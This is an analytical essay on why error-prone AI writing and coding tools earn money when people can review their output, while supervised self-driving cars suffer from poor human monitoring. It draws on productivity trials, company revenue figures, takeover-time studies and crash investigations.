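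The break-even reliability also depends on how quickly the user could do the task by hand. If prompting and checking take 15 minutes, it is 25% for somebody who needs an hour and 75% for an expert who needs only 20 minutes. Becker and colleagues found some evidence of this effect, since the slowdown was greater on tasks that the programmers already knew how to do.

Expertise can also help, because experts know what to ask for and can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject of the work. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers, which suggests that knowing the problem can matter more than knowing how to program.

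The tools have also improved. Willison dates the improvement to November 2025, when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out. He says that code from agents mostly worked before then but needed very close attention, and that afterwards it did what he asked almost every time. This is one programmer's experience, but Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects they measured rose around major model releases, so METR's 19% slowdown should be read as a result about early 2025.

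Finally, the trials measure different outcomes. Programmers can produce more commits or pull requests without finishing more work, for example by splitting a change into smaller pieces. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, designed a trial that could separate some of these causes. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian services firm to no AI, weaker AI or stronger AI, after measuring their experience and skills. They have not yet posted results in the trial registry.

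### When people stop checking

The main objection to the first premise is that people who can check a draft often don't. Noy and Zhang found that a third of the participants with access to ChatGPT submitted its first answer without editing it. Those who edited were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing did not lead to higher grades. Doing little or no editing was sensible for these assignments, because evaluators rated unedited ChatGPT output just as highly and did not check facts, but it would be a bad habit in work where facts matter.

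Some lawyers have filed AI-generated drafts without checking the citations. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and in April 2026 Willison cited a database that listed 1,228 legal cases involving such inventions. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, so the time needed for checking does not explain these errors. The database can include only inventions that somebody noticed, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings involved AI.

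Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. This supports the idea that drafting is a good use for an imperfect system, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. A writer who reworks a draft is creating content, but accepting or rejecting a finished draft is a decision, so a manager who only approves drafts is doing the kind of task in which people tend to do badly.

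*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examines whether programmers grow careless as agents improve, using data on 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers in the comparison projects may have used AI privately, which would hide an effect of AI on reviewing. The developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more, which would be unexpected if they had become complacent.

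People may also lose the understanding that checking requires. In an Anthropic trial, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI assistance scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for the others, and were only marginally faster, PPC Land reported. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well. When participants then had to extend their code without the agent, the code's higher quality helped them, but their weaker understanding held them back.

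One reply to the objection is that a person who skips a check can often make it later. The programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, often because they wanted to see where it led. More than half the time, they checked it next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

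Later checks fail when the draft has already taken effect, as when a lawyer has filed a document or a company has released a program with a security hole. They also fail when an error has no visible symptoms or each reviewer assumes that another has looked. Even a successful late check may leave someone else with extra work. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards, and experienced core developers did a disproportionate share of it. Judges and opposing lawyers do similar unpaid work when they look up invented cases.

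### When agents write more than people can read

Demirer and colleagues found that programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but released only 1.3 times as much software. The researchers attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as review.

In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If the two have equal weight, for illustration, a stage's output is

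Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people also put more effort into the later stages.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review times rose by 49%, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article about the research. Reviewers were evidently still finding problems, which is some evidence against general complacency, but the extra reviewing reduced what their firms gained from the agents.

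Programmers can rely on tests instead of reading every line. Coding agents now run tests and fix what fails before a person sees the result. Willison describes a rule at the company StrongDM that nobody reads the code. This is safe only if the tests cover everything that matters. In early work on the projects from METR's first trial, agents often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into each, and the tests will still pass. One precaution is to hide some tests from the agent, as Bennett and colleagues did in their trial. Participants and their AI tools could see how many tests the code had passed but not the tests themselves.

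A team can also audit a random sample, as in Lijo's model, to show that errors are rare enough to leave the rest unread. But a sample measures the error rate without doing much to lower it. A reviewer who reads 5% of the changes and catches 90% of the errors in them removes only 4.5% of all errors. The team also has to repeat the audit when it switches to a new AI model. Sampling therefore suits changes that do little harm if they are wrong, but people still need to read every change that affects payments or security.

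Another model can review everything. Suppose 10% of changes contain an error and the reviewing model catches 80% of them. Errors then remain in 2% of changes, and a person who catches 90% of those would reduce that to 0.2%. This calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than other errors for the next reviewer to catch. Two copies of the same model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, in which case the second adds little. A model can also check too little, as the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment did when its instructions understated the error rate.

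Willison is wary even of his own programs when an agent has written them in an hour, complete with tests and documentation. When he chooses other people's software, he cares most that they have already used it for months.

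## How language models earned money while unreliable

Companies sold language models for years before the models could reliably do whole tasks. Buyers of the early products read the output and bore the consequences of most mistakes. This fits the premise that text and coding tools start to sell early, while their capabilities are still limited. But language models have other commercial advantages, and most of the revenue came only after the models had improved a great deal.

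### From slogans to coding agents

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in 2020. The company said that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using it to produce 4.5 billion words a day. Some of the first applications to find paying customers wrote advertising copy. Customers of one, Jasper, typed in a few facts about a product and received several slogans or paragraphs to choose from. Press reports put Jasper's revenue in 2021, its first year, at about $45 million.

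A language model can be useful for marketing copy despite a poor success rate, because a marketer needs only one good slogan and can reject a bad one in seconds. If each slogan has a 30% chance of being usable, and the chances are independent, a batch of five contains at least one usable slogan 83% of the time.

GitHub Copilot used the same arrangement for code, and the programmer or a colleague fixed any bugs that got through. Microsoft reported more than a million paying Copilot users in October 2023. In July 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Copilot had become a larger business than all of GitHub was when Microsoft bought it in 2018.

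When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers. The company still began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by November 2023 and more than 1 billion by August 2026, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*.

AI code editors came next. Anysphere, which makes the editor Cursor, announced in June 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $500 million, and in November that it had passed $1 billion. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Claude Code's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm Inter Capital.

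Buyers pay for failures more directly when they use agents. Sacra reports that Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage charges. Under these charges, customers pay for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so they pay for abandoned attempts as well as successful ones.

The law on more serious errors is unsettled. Anthropic has warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It also lists fabricated outputs among its business risks (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

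### Run rate and recognised revenue

Many of these figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year. When sales are growing fast, a run rate can differ widely from recognised revenue, which is what a company has earned in a period under accounting rules.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to documents it filed before offering shares to the public (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). One busy month can therefore raise the figure sharply. The figure can also include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Sacra puts these customers' share of revenue at 5% to 7% in the first nine months of 2026.

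Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November. It added quarterly results, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The table combines recognised revenue from the filings with run rates from Sacra, Ehsan, Fortune (2026) and the newsletter The State of AI. The middle column shows each quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

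| Period | Recognised revenue | Quarter × 4 | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | n/a | About $9 billion at year end |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion in February |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | More than $47 billion in May |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | About $71 billion on 30 September |
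| October 2026 | n/a | n/a | About $81 billion on 31 October |

In 2023, Anthropic's revenue for the whole year was $41 million, according to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*.

OpenAI is still privately held and publishes less. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave annualized revenue of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

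Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates is risky because the companies may not measure revenue in the same way (Axios, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly because of a different accounting treatment. Anthropic's recognised revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's in the third quarter.

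Coding accounts for a large but uncertain share of this money. In February 2026, Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Coding's total share was higher, because companies such as Anysphere also buy access to Anthropic's models for their own programming tools. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Blake reports only that business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, partly because of coding agents. Companies spent $34 billion on AI coding across all suppliers in 2026, 70% of it with two suppliers (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*).

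### What people ask for and how much they delegate

If people buy language models because they can check the output, they should tend to request work that is easy to check. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and outside economists. They used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from consumer-plan users, so that no researcher had to read private conversations.

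Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025. About two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. This fits the review explanation well. Somebody who pastes in an email and asks for a politer version already knows what it should say, and can reject the new one at a glance. (Translation is an exception if the user can't read the other language.)

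Other results fit less well. Writing fell from 36% of all messages to 24% over about a year, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. People who ask factual questions often don't know the answer, so they cannot judge the reply without looking it up elsewhere. Programming, where tests make checking easiest, made up only about 4% of messages, although many programmers use other tools. Most messages had nothing to do with work, where a wrong answer may do little harm. The study also recorded what people asked for, so it does not show whether those who requested an edit read the result carefully.

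Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people share work with its model, Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion, or only passes back errors for Claude to fix. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the September 2025 edition, 49% of conversations in the chat application were automation and 47% were augmentation. By November 2025, automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation had risen to 52%.

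Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API) delegate much more. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of their use showed automation patterns and 12% showed augmentation. This seems to be strong evidence against the review explanation, because large businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that customers spending at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026.

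But the Index describes how a person and a model interact while the model works, and people can also review the work afterwards. A company might generate a thousand product descriptions without any conversation and then have an editor read each one. The API figures show that customers want to delegate, but they don't measure how much of the finished work anyone checks. They were also collected before Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026, and before the company earned most of its revenue.

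### Customer service without a reviewer

Customer service is a better test, because a chatbot's answer usually reaches the customer before any employee sees it. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched them on customer satisfaction. It also reported a 25% fall in repeat inquiries.

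In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, but it kept the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. All these figures come from Klarna, which was promoting its use of AI to investors, and none of them measures how often the assistant gave a wrong answer.

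An unreliable language model can be worth using because unchecked work saves time whenever the error rate is below t/L, where t is the time a task takes by hand and L is the loss from a missed error, measured in time. If an employee needs 10 minutes to answer a query and correcting a wrong answer takes 30, the model breaks even when 67% of its answers are right. Customers often catch the errors themselves, for example when a refund doesn't arrive and they write again. If the loss from a wrong answer is equivalent to 1,000 minutes, perhaps because the customer leaves, the break-even reliability rises to 99%.

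A wrong answer to an ordinary support query can be expensive, as Cursor found in April 2025. A fault was logging users out when they switched between computers, and an AI support agent told some of them that this was a new policy allowing one device per subscription. No such policy existed, but some users announced that they were cancelling before the company could correct the answer. One of Cursor's founders apologised publicly, and the company started to label AI replies to support emails.

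A company can also be liable for its chatbot's errors. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. He used the chatbot in November 2022, so it may not have been based on a large language model, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whatever produced it.

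These cases suggest that review does not fully explain how error-prone systems earn money. Such a system can also earn money without review if its mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them later. Klarna's assistant also depended on dividing the work by case, since people still handled a third of the chats. A driverless taxi can hand over some cases too, but a collision cannot be undone.

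### Other explanations for the sales

A language model's work is easier to check than a driverless car's, and the model can also do more kinds of work. One model can translate a letter, draft an advertisement and write a program, so its developer can spread the cost over many markets. This breadth let Jasper build a business without training its own model. It also hurt Jasper later, when ChatGPT offered similar drafts and could do many other tasks, and Jasper laid off staff in 2023.

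The wide range of tasks that language models can do probably explains the size of their market better than it explains why anyone would buy an error-prone tool. Narrow products have sold simply because people could review their output. Translators were paid to correct machine drafts well before ChatGPT, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for that work, ISO 18587, in 2017. Copilot also offered little beyond code completion when it went on sale.

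Language models are also easier to distribute than driverless cars. A developer can offer a new model to every customer on the same day, whereas a robotaxi company has to equip each car and obtain permits. Sacra notes that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Selling language models still takes a great deal of hardware, though customers don't have to buy or install it. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

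Being cheap to copy and needing no permit explains how quickly a useful product can spread, but not what makes it useful. Supervised driving software could help separate the effects of distribution and permits from that of usefulness, because carmakers can send it to cars people already own and, in the United States, don't need a robotaxi permit to do so. If distribution and permits were the main obstacles in driving, this software should have sold about as readily as writing assistants.

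Prices may also have been too low to cover costs. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Microsoft lost an average of more than $20 a month on each Copilot user early that year. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money even on its $200 subscription because people used it so much.

For the early coding assistants, the subsidy was small compared with the value of a programmer's time. If an hour of that time costs $60, Copilot's $10 monthly price equals 10 minutes of work, and a price that covered Microsoft's loss would have equaled a little over half an hour. A programmer who expected to save an hour a month would have paid either price. Such expectations may be wrong, though. The experts in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

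Subsidies could matter more for agents, which use far more computing. Lorica calculates that in early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including the cost of training new models. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. At Anthropic, at least, sales have kept growing since revenue overtook computing costs.

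OpenAI is in a weaker position, with an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Companies also spend heavily on research and future models, so such a loss does not prove that OpenAI sells subscriptions below cost. A clearer test would be to raise prices to cover the full cost of serving each customer and see how many stayed.

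Rapid improvement is the most convincing rival explanation for the recent growth. Anthropic earned 3.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Claude Code's run rate rose from $1 billion to $2.5 billion in the three months after November 2025, when Willison says coding agents improved.

Customers also respond to differences in quality between suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. OpenAI's revenue accelerated in the same quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links this to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. OpenAI had also cut its prices, so quality was not the only cause.

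People paid for Jasper and Copilot before the models improved, so improvement cannot explain those early sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, which is more growth than time savings on the same tasks would predict. For a task that takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to prompt and check, raising reliability from 60% to 90% increases the average saving from 21 minutes to 39. Customers must have found new uses or given the models much longer tasks, for which earlier models may have been too unreliable. Sacra reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before (net revenue retention of about 900%), though part of that increase may reflect agents using more tokens per task. Sales for long programming tasks may therefore have depended on models reaching a reliability threshold, even though people could check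 the results.

Comparing different uses of the same model would test the review explanation more directly, because the developer, distribution and underlying technology would be the same. The evidence so far is mixed. Rijo reports that people who use Anthropic's Enterprise plan for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average, as one would expect if code were unusually easy to check. But programming agents also use a lot of computing, so their users would pay more anyway. According to Anthropic, businesses and other users adopted Claude Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, though Cowork launched with better models and a larger customer base.

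An experiment could show more clearly whether people adopt agents because they can review the work first. A company could give all its teams the same agent and randomly assign some to approve its work before it takes effect, while the other teams have no approval step. If review explains adoption, the teams without it should stop using the agent for payments or security changes but keep using it for work such as internal summaries, where mistakes do little harm. If price, distribution or general quality matters more, both groups should use it for much the same tasks.

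## Why people supervise automated cars badly

The third premise is that supervised driving frees none of the driver's time and that people supervise badly. The first part is true by definition. Experiments and crash investigations support the second part, but there is much less evidence on how many crashes bad supervision causes on public roads.

### How a handoff goes wrong

A handoff can begin in two ways. A Level 3 car prompts the driver to take over. In supervised driving there may be no prompt, so the driver also has to notice that something is wrong. The handoff problem is that a person who has had almost nothing to do must suddenly drive well. It develops in steps:

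1. The car drives without trouble for a long time. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of an automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, which is two and a half to four hours at 60 mph.
2. The driver's vigilance falls. Having too little to do can tire people, as overwork does, and their thoughts wander.
3. The driver loses track of the scene, such as which cars are alongside and what the car in front is doing.
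4. The car meets something it can't handle, such as a vehicle stopped in its lane.
5. The driver has a few seconds to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out.

### Why better automation can make its supervisor worse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of these steps decades before cars could steer themselves. She wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation made people worse at both jobs.

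Lisanne Bainbridge noted in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even highly motivated people can watch an uneventful display effectively for only about half an hour. Manual skills also fade without practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning must act without that knowledge, and the job is harder than usual because something has gone wrong.

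Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely practise. The first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and she worried that later generations would not have those skills. The blog post *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) applies this to a hypothetical car that hands over control once in 15,000 miles. Its owner would drive less than once a year, perhaps 50 times in a lifetime, and always in a situation too complex for the software.

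Improving a system can therefore make the driver and the car less safe together. As in the earlier formula for supervised driving, a crash happens when the system fails and the driver doesn't catch the failure. Suppose a person driving by hand crashes on one trip in 100,000. The catch rates in this table are invented, but they fall as failures become rarer, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

| System's failures | Share the driver catches | Crashes with both |
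|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 99.5% | 1 trip in 200,000 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 80% | 1 trip in 50,000 |
| 1 trip in 1,000,000 | None | 1 trip in 1,000,000 |

The first system halves the driver's crash rate. The second fails a tenth as often as the first but causes four times as many crashes, because the driver now misses 20% of its failures instead of 0.5%. The third is so reliable that the driver could sleep. With these numbers, the second system is the most dangerous because it is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention, but it still needs the driver to catch its failures.

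### Google's test on its own employees

Google encountered the handoff problem while developing a car that would drive itself on highways and ask the driver to take over in difficult situations. In 2013 it filmed employees using the cars. The videos showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* quotes an article by the journalist John Markoff in which two former Google engineers said that employees had also climbed into the back seat and out of a window.

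A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to develop only cars that need no driver. John Krafcik, who later became chief executive of Waymo, called the videos "pretty scary" and said people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". By 2017 Waymo gave its passengers only two driving controls, a button to start the ride and another to have the car pull over.

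The videos show what some employees did but not how many did it. Krafcik also had a commercial reason to publicise them, since other companies were selling features like the one his company had abandoned. The decision to abandon it is stronger evidence, because Google gave up what it had seen as a quick way to get a product on the market, years before it had a robotaxi service to sell.

### Drivers who looked at the hazard and hit it

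One possible remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments, with 106 drivers, on how well this works. All the researchers worked for the carmaker Volvo.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes two of the experiments in detail. The 76 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car around a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car seemed to be driving itself, but the researchers were simulating the automation with help from a safety driver in the back seat. They told participants to supervise continuously and gave examples of what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty participants learned this in a classroom and 16 from written instructions. Anyone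 who looked away too long or too often received a reminder, and 30 participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. Drivers could have glimpsed the object earlier from the top of a rise. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

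The reminders had kept people watching the road. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made little difference. Of the 30 who had to, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, around half never steered, and none braked.

When Victor and colleagues asked afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, despite their instructions. A driver who expects this can see an obstacle clearly and still not realise they need to act until it is too late. The researchers therefore recommend that carmakers either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge.

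Inattention also contributed. According to an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes might help, but it cannot detect whether the driver understands what they see.

Pipkorn and colleagues then compared drivers by how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. All 21 crashes happened among the 46 drivers who reported high trust, and none among the 26 who reported low trust or the four in between. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. But participants rated their trust only after the event, and drivers who had just hit the object had a reason to say they had relied on the car.

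The 28% comes from tests with a deliberately difficult hazard, no other traffic, and participants who knew they were in a study, so it is not an estimate of how often drivers miss failures on real roads. None of these 76 drivers faced the hazard while driving by hand, so the experiments do not show how many would have crashed without automation. Still, if drivers caught only 72% of failures in general, the system would have to fail on fewer than about one trip in 28,000 to make the driver in the table above safer.

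### How long it takes to regain control

At Level 3, the car prompts the driver to take over, so safety depends partly on how early the prompt comes. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long people take to resume control when there is no emergency. Their 26 participants, driving a simulator at 70 mph, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 195 feet in 1.9 seconds and half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Participants who were busy with another task took longer.

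Eriksson and Stanton argued that carmakers should design for the full range of drivers, not the average one. Earlier research had focused on emergencies, in which people react faster but may swerve or brake harshly. On long trips, drivers may take even longer than the slow times in this experiment, because the prompts came every 30 to 45 seconds and participants had little time to lose track of the road.

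*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 publications and cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover measurements. Average takeover times in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly, but a minority take much longer, so a warning long enough for the average driver would be too short for many others. These times also end at the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation.

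A longer warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues found that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. The car would also have to predict the problem sooner. At 70 mph, giving 25.7 seconds' notice of a fixed obstacle means identifying it half a mile away.

### Crash records of older cars

If supervised driving made people much safer or more dangerous, the effect might appear in crash records. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, looked for it in police reports on Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She compared cars that had supervised driving with similar cars that had only emergency features, such as automatic braking and lane departure prevention.

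Cicchino found no significant difference in how often the BMWs left their lanes. She could not isolate the effect of supervised driving on rear-end crashes, because the BMWs that had it also had better automatic braking.

The Nissan results looked more promising, but the company's ProPILOT Assist system could hardly have produced all of them. On highways and other roads with limited access, Rogues with the system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those with only automatic braking, and 25% fewer lane departure crashes than those with only lane departure prevention. The differences were larger, at 43% and 31%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system.

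Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and the gap in lane departure crashes on highways grew to 43% in the dark. Other differences between the cars or their buyers could also contribute. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that supervised driving prevents crashes.

IIHS (2024) found a similar result in insurance claims for the same models. Forward collision warnings and automatic braking were associated with fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but supervised automation brought no significant further reduction. The institute's president, David Harkey, compared supervised automation to power windows and heated seats.

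These studies do not show that supervised driving causes crashes either. Neither data source recorded whether the system was on at the time, and a small benefit or harm on highways could go undetected in data that also covers all other driving. The cars were also five to 11 years old when the results came out, and newer systems may perform differently.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Many newer cars have a camera that monitors the driver's face. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, relies on one. In early 2024, drivers using BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three other drivers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes and found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered just before impact.

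Both crashes resembled the Volvo experiments. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the driver of a car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A driver who had often seen the car slow for moving traffic could easily have expected it to stop for a stationary vehicle.

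The camera could miss distracted drivers. It counted a driver as distracted only after they had looked away for five seconds straight, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The driver in San Antonio looked away repeatedly, probably at the navigation screen. The driver in Philadelphia was probably looking at a phone in the same line of sight as the road, which the system could not distinguish from watching the road. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect both kinds of distraction, and it called the safety benefits of supervised driving "questionable".

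Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. That driver was also speeding through a work zone in Philadelphia, so poor supervision was not the only problem. But BlueCruise had allowed her to set the speed, and its camera does not check for impairment.

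Other manufacturers' safeguards have weaknesses too. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the researcher Alexandra Mueller said many cars don't adequately check whether the driver is watching the road or ready to take over. Claims Journal reported that systems from eight carmakers, including Tesla, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, received the lowest rating, "poor".

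The design of the controls may also matter. Some systems switch off whenever the driver steers, while others allow small adjustments. Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners and suggested in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that people may hesitate to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system. Allowing adjustments can't be a complete solution, since BlueCruise allows them.

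### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can change lanes and obey traffic signals, but it is a Level 2 system that requires constant attention. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot, its simpler system. Some drivers still don't pay attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) cites an NBC News report that identified 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The congressman asked regulators whether they had tested what happens when drivers wear sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera that monitors them. The videos show that people can sleep while a Tesla drives, but not how often they do.

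Even an attentive driver may get little warning. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or something similar had impaired the cameras of Tesla's FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in these crashes the system did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. The agency has moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation.

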